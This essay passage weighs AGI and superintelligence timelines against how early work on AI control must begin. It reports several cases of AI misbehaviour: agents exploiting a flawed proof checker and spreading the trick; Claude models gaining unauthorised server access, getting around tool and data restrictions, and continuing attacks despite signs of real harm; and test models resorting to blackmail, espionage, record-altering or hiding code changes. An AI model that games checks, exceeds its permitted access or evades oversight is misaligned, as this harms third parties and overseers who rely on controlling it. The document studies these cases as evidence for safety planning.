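Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Machines could do their own research. Companies could keep increasing computing power, data and model size. Researchers could discover a fundamentally different kind of AI. Or large groups of AGI systems could become far more capable than their members, as a company can do things none of its employees could do alone. Several of these could happen at once, and each could speed up the others.

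An AI system can improve itself without new code. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, while its design stayed the same. AI systems could similarly write proofs, software and explanations that later systems learn from.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss seven possible bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
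| Data | Models run out of good human text, perhaps this decade | Simulations, self-play and text that models generate |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy stop growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient hardware and software |
| Method | Large neural networks of the present kind turn out not to be enough | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Many more artificial researchers |
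| Abstraction | Models trained on human ideas can't form really new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure progress beyond the human level | AI systems that design and check tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

They answer the objection that research gets harder by comparing two growth rates. Keeping chip progress going has taken 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year. This reply is strong if the main shortage is of researchers, but weaker if it is of computing power, because the same computers would have to run both the artificial researchers and their experiments.

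The abstraction bottleneck is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis has suggested testing whether an AI with the information Einstein had could produce the same theory. AI's recent mathematical proofs do not settle whether it could, since a proof can be new without introducing a new way of thinking. But most human scientists never introduce a new way of thinking, so a machine could fail Hassabis's test and still be AGI.

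Evaluation may be the hardest of the seven to avoid, because a machine that improves itself needs a way to tell better from worse. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If a company had used that checker to decide which agents to improve, it would have selected for cheating. Programming and mathematics usually have better checks than this, so machines may become superhuman there first.

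The report gives no probability or date for superintelligence. It concludes that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, and that society may face a series of large changes instead of a single one when AGI arrives. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion.

### What experts expected

In their 2012–13 poll, Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines. The table shows respondents' median estimates of the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of reaching human level.

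| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 10% | 75% |

The overall figures look more like a steady chance of superintelligence each year than an intelligence explosion. A 10% chance within two years is about 5% a year, which would reach 79% after thirty years, close to the 75% that respondents gave. At that rate, the chance would pass one half about 13 years after AGI. AGI conference participants, the largest group, were much more confident than the most cited researchers and pulled the overall median up.

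Respondents gave these answers before language models existed in anything like their present form and before AI had started to speed up its own development. They also had no way to observe what they were estimating. Their 10% for a two-year gap is therefore a poor guide to the chance of one now, and the evidence since then mostly suggests a higher figure.

The time between AGI and superintelligence also depends on how each is defined. A machine that met AI Impacts' strict "every task" standard by a wide margin would already be a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues measure from a machine that matches the median human at most cognitive tasks to one that outperforms tens of thousands of experts, so the gap under their definitions could last for years even if progress were very fast.

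## When work on control has to begin

A late date for superintelligence is reassuring only if people can learn to control it before then. Suppose this takes L years of work, the lead time. Work that starts today will finish too late if superintelligence arrives within L years. For a simple case, assume that superintelligence arrives at the same time as AGI and that L is 15, although nobody knows the real figure.

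Consider again the person who gives 20% to AGI never arriving, 40% to a slow future with a median wait of 200 years, and 40% to a fast future with a median wait of 10 years. With a constant yearly chance in each future, the chance that work starting today is too late is

0.4 × (1 − 2^(−15/200)) + 0.4 × (1 − 2^(−15/10)) ≈ 0.020 + 0.259,

or about 28%. That is high for someone whose overall median is 84 years. If superintelligence came five years after AGI instead, the figure would be 21%.

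Someone who waits ten years and then does 15 years of work finishes at the same time as someone who starts a 25-year job today. The table shows the chance that superintelligence arrives before the work is finished. The last two columns both have a median of 200 years. In one, AGI is equally likely to arrive every year. In the other, it follows a steady series of small advances, modelled as a bell curve around 200 years with a standard deviation of 20.

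| Years until the work is finished | 20% never, 40% slow, 40% fast | 200-year median, constant chance | 200-year median, steady march |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 2% | almost none |
| 15 | 28% | 5% | almost none |
| 25 | 36% | 8% | almost none |
| 50 | 45% | 16% | almost none |
| 150 | 56% | 41% | under 1% |

The two 200-year forecasts lead to very different plans. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the expected wait never gets shorter. After fifty years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next 15 is still 5%, so there is no point in waiting for a better time to start work on control. If progress is steady instead, people could do nothing for 135 years and still be more than 99% likely to finish that work in time.

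Hanson accepted this when he spoke to AI Impacts in 2019. He said that if AGI really had a 1-in-200 chance of arriving each year, the chance for the coming year would be high enough to justify doing something. He was relaxed because he expected steady progress and thought experienced researchers could tell that AGI was far off. He also said that someone with no idea how close the field was would be left treating the arrival date as more or less random.

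The calculation treats the work as worthless until it is finished, which is too strict. Ten years of a 15-year programme might provide most of the protection, or hardly any.

### Control of machines that fall short of AGI

Landgrebe and Smith have the simplest reason for not starting, because if AGI is impossible, nobody will ever have to control a superintelligence. Their book is subtitled *AI without fear*, and they dismiss as hyperbole the idea that hyperintelligent machines will "switch off" mankind. But their position is only as reassuring as the case for impossibility is strong. Someone who was 90% sure that AGI was impossible, and who split the other 10% equally between the slow and fast futures, would still face a 3.5% chance that a 15-year effort starting today was too late, and an airline would ground a plane for a much smaller risk.

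Landgrebe and Smith's argument also covers only machines that match people, and people already have trouble controlling machines that don't. They say themselves that AI-written code too often causes outages once companies deploy it, and give failures at Amazon in March 2026 as an example. They still think language models are very effective at programming if people review the output carefully.

Some failures go beyond faulty code. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic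 says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that one model told a police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

It considered these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been taking part in hacking exercises. Testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. This mistake excuses much of what Claude did. However, when Anthropic later edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The models did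 keep to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done.

These incidents were also difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. Staff came across the fourth while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Olson reports that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most were not known to have caused any harm.

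Doubt about AGI is therefore no reason to put off work on controlling existing systems. It is less clear how much of that work will help with superintelligence. Incident reporting and secure test environments should be useful either way. But Anthropic found these cases by searching records of what Claude had done, and a machine far more capable than its inspectors might leave records that look harmless.

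### Asteroids and the year 1000

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replied that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed. He thought a better Mars analogy would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

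Russell is right that distance in time alone is a bad reason to wait. But the asteroid has a known arrival date and orbit, so engineers could calculate how hard they had to push it, and they could practise on a harmless one, as NASA did with DART. Nobody working on superintelligence in 2019 had anything comparable, so the comparison doesn't show that useful work was available.

Hanson argues for waiting because people can do little about a problem they don't yet understand. He asked AI Impacts to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They would have known far too little to help. Engineers do plan for accidents that never happen, but they work from a particular design, such as the drawings of a nuclear plant, and ask what would follow if a certain strut broke or pipe burst. Most dangers also appear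 on a small scale first. Car crashes, for instance, are local and frequent, so people can study real ones. Resources saved now will also be available later, when people know more about the problem.

Hanson allowed one major exception, a machine that appears suddenly and fully formed, but thought other people overestimated its likelihood. He still wanted between ten and a hundred people to keep thinking about the problem, and suggested a tracking system to show when more were needed. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, thought Hanson's long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

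Hanson's expectation about warnings has held up fairly well. The incidents at Anthropic look much like car crashes, in that they were limited in scope and gave researchers something real to study. In 2019 he said that people should deal with concrete problems as they appeared, so by his own standard much direct work was due by 2026.

The tracking system is more of a problem. One measure he proposed was the automation of US jobs, using a database in which people rate about 800 occupations on a five-point scale. The pattern had hardly changed in twenty years, and changes in automation had almost no effect on wages or employment. But the automation of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, would barely register in such a database. Only thousands of people worldwide do frontier AI research, so their jobs could change completely without moving a national average. GovAI's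 *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier.

### Which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* that the right time to begin depends on the kind of work. His main reason to wait was nearsightedness, his term for the difficulty of seeing distant dangers clearly. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger or a different part of the problem was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

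Other considerations favour an early start:

- Course setting means working out which problems deserve the effort. A wrong choice costs more the longer people stick with it.
- Self-improvement includes training people and running organisations better. The benefits last longer if they begin sooner.
- Growth means raising money and recruiting. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its focus or collapse.
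- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, as builders must finish one storey before starting the next.

L can't be shorter than the time needed for the steps that must be done in sequence. If control required ten discoveries, each building on the last and each taking 18 months, it would take 15 years however many people worked on it. Ord was least sure about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

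He concluded that people should mostly prepare in general ways for about a decade and do more direct research after that. He relied on Müller and Bostrom's poll, which suggested that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. That decade ended in 2024, and many forecasts have moved closer since, so direct research is now due on his schedule too.

Owen Cotton-Barratt later persuaded him that there was also a case for doing some direct research early, as a hedge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives early, after only 100 person-years of research, and a 90% chance that it arrives late, after 10,000. If research has diminishing returns, so that each 1% increase in the total does the same amount of good, one extra person-year adds 1% in the early case and 0.01% in the late one. The unlikely early case then accounts for more than nine-tenths of the expected benefit.

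Ord returned to the subject twelve years later in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay that the research organisation Forethought also published. His median estimate is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within five years, so a project that needs five years to have an effect, such as a book, keeps roughly 80% of its value. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may neglect slower projects.

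Ord also disagrees with Hanson about warnings. He expects the dates to remain uncertain until the events are about to happen, when only crude responses will be left. He compares officials who wait for certainty to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Some of his proposals are for immediate action. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues for banning AI systems whose step-by-step reasoning people can't monitor.

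### What early work has produced

AI governance is probably the best example of successful early work. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before writing *Broad Timelines*, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners, and many governments wanted their help. If a field takes ten years to grow, somebody has to see the need for it ten years ahead, and in 2016 few forecasters expected to need this one so soon. That makes it hard to follow Hanson's advice to build a field only just before people need it.

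Abstract thinking about control has a mixed record. In 2019, Russell warned that a machine pursuing a goal might know it was causing problems for people and carry on, because nobody had included those problems in the goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the hacking incidents partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Russell had described a real kind of failure in advance, without a concrete design to study, but his description did not prevent it. He also expected capable machines to resist being switched off, but the models in these incidents sometimes tried to stop of their own accord.

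Researchers have had more success reducing failures when they had a system to test. They put leading models into invented scenarios and found that some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Its alignment research blog now collects other cases, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, so that developers can measure and guard against similar failures. This supports Hanson's view that concrete systems make work on control much easier. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a fix for one blackmail test may not work in situations nobody has tested.

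Wasted work is harder to document, since people seldom publish research that led nowhere. Hanson gave people who worry about AI risk some credit for advancing decision theory after it had stalled, but he didn't think AI was what made this progress useful. Ord's guess that early research is worth less than a tenth as much as later research may well be fair for work of this kind.

### False alarms and late starts

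Starting too early wastes money and damages credibility. Hanson worried particularly about credibility. He said that enthusiasts for space colonisation had been announcing for fifty years that its time had come, and the public had learned to ignore them. People had been raising alarms about robots for even longer, and if they kept doing so, perhaps nobody would listen when the danger was real. He thought it safer to warn that a pipe could break and somebody ought to fix it than to predict that it would break soon.

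Ord makes a similar point about dates. People tend to treat a single predicted year as a promise, and he expects that if 2027 passes without incident, the public will hold it against those who worry about AI. Both points are good reasons to give probabilities. But careful wording doesn't guarantee a response. Hanson cited computer security experts as people who warn accurately and with suitable caveats, and he said that most firms ignore them.

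For the person with the mixed forecast, starting now instead of in ten years lowers the chance of being late from 36% to 28% (8.4 percentage points before rounding). By a rough comparison, starting now is worthwhile if being late would do more than about 12 times as much harm as starting ten years early. With a 200-year median and a constant yearly chance, the threshold is about 31 times. With steady progress, starting ten years earlier makes practically no difference to the chance of being late, so it would be a waste.

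These ratios assume that a year of early work brings the finish a year closer. If early work is only a tenth as productive, ten years bring the finish forward by one year, and the ratio for the mixed forecast rises to about 160. If early work is useless, no ratio would justify it. Losing control of a superintelligence could easily do thousands of times as much harm as a decade of unnecessary research, so even work at a tenth of normal productivity would probably be worth doing. The strongest argument for delay is therefore that early work would achieve nothing, but this became much harder to defend once researchers had capable systems to study.

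### The warning of September 2026

In the GovAI paper, a white paper from September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and others write, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, also lists Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as a co-author.

If that is right, people have to count the lead time back from the start of the explosion, not from the arrival of superintelligence. This resembles the exception Hanson allowed in 2019, though it doesn't require a machine that appears from nowhere. Progress could be gradual for years and then become too fast for governments to follow. The white paper does not claim that this will happen, only that there would be little time to adjust if it did.

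Olson reports that they want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research, and to slow or pause it if necessary. They also suggest compulsory incident reporting, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. Most of these measures would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, and none requires knowing how to control a superintelligence. They would probably take a few years to put in place, much of it spent passing laws and hiring staff. Being able to pause could also allow time for technical work that takes longer.

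Some problems arise too early for people to leave them to an aligned superintelligence, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Control has to be one of them, since people would need to have solved it before they could trust the superintelligence's answer. They could still get help with that technical work from weaker systems whose output they can check. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review 9.2 million of the transcripts in its search for incidents, which would take one person more than seventy years of full-time work at one minute per transcript. If help of this kind cut the lead time from 15 years to 5, the chance of being late under the mixed forecast would fall from 28% to 12%.
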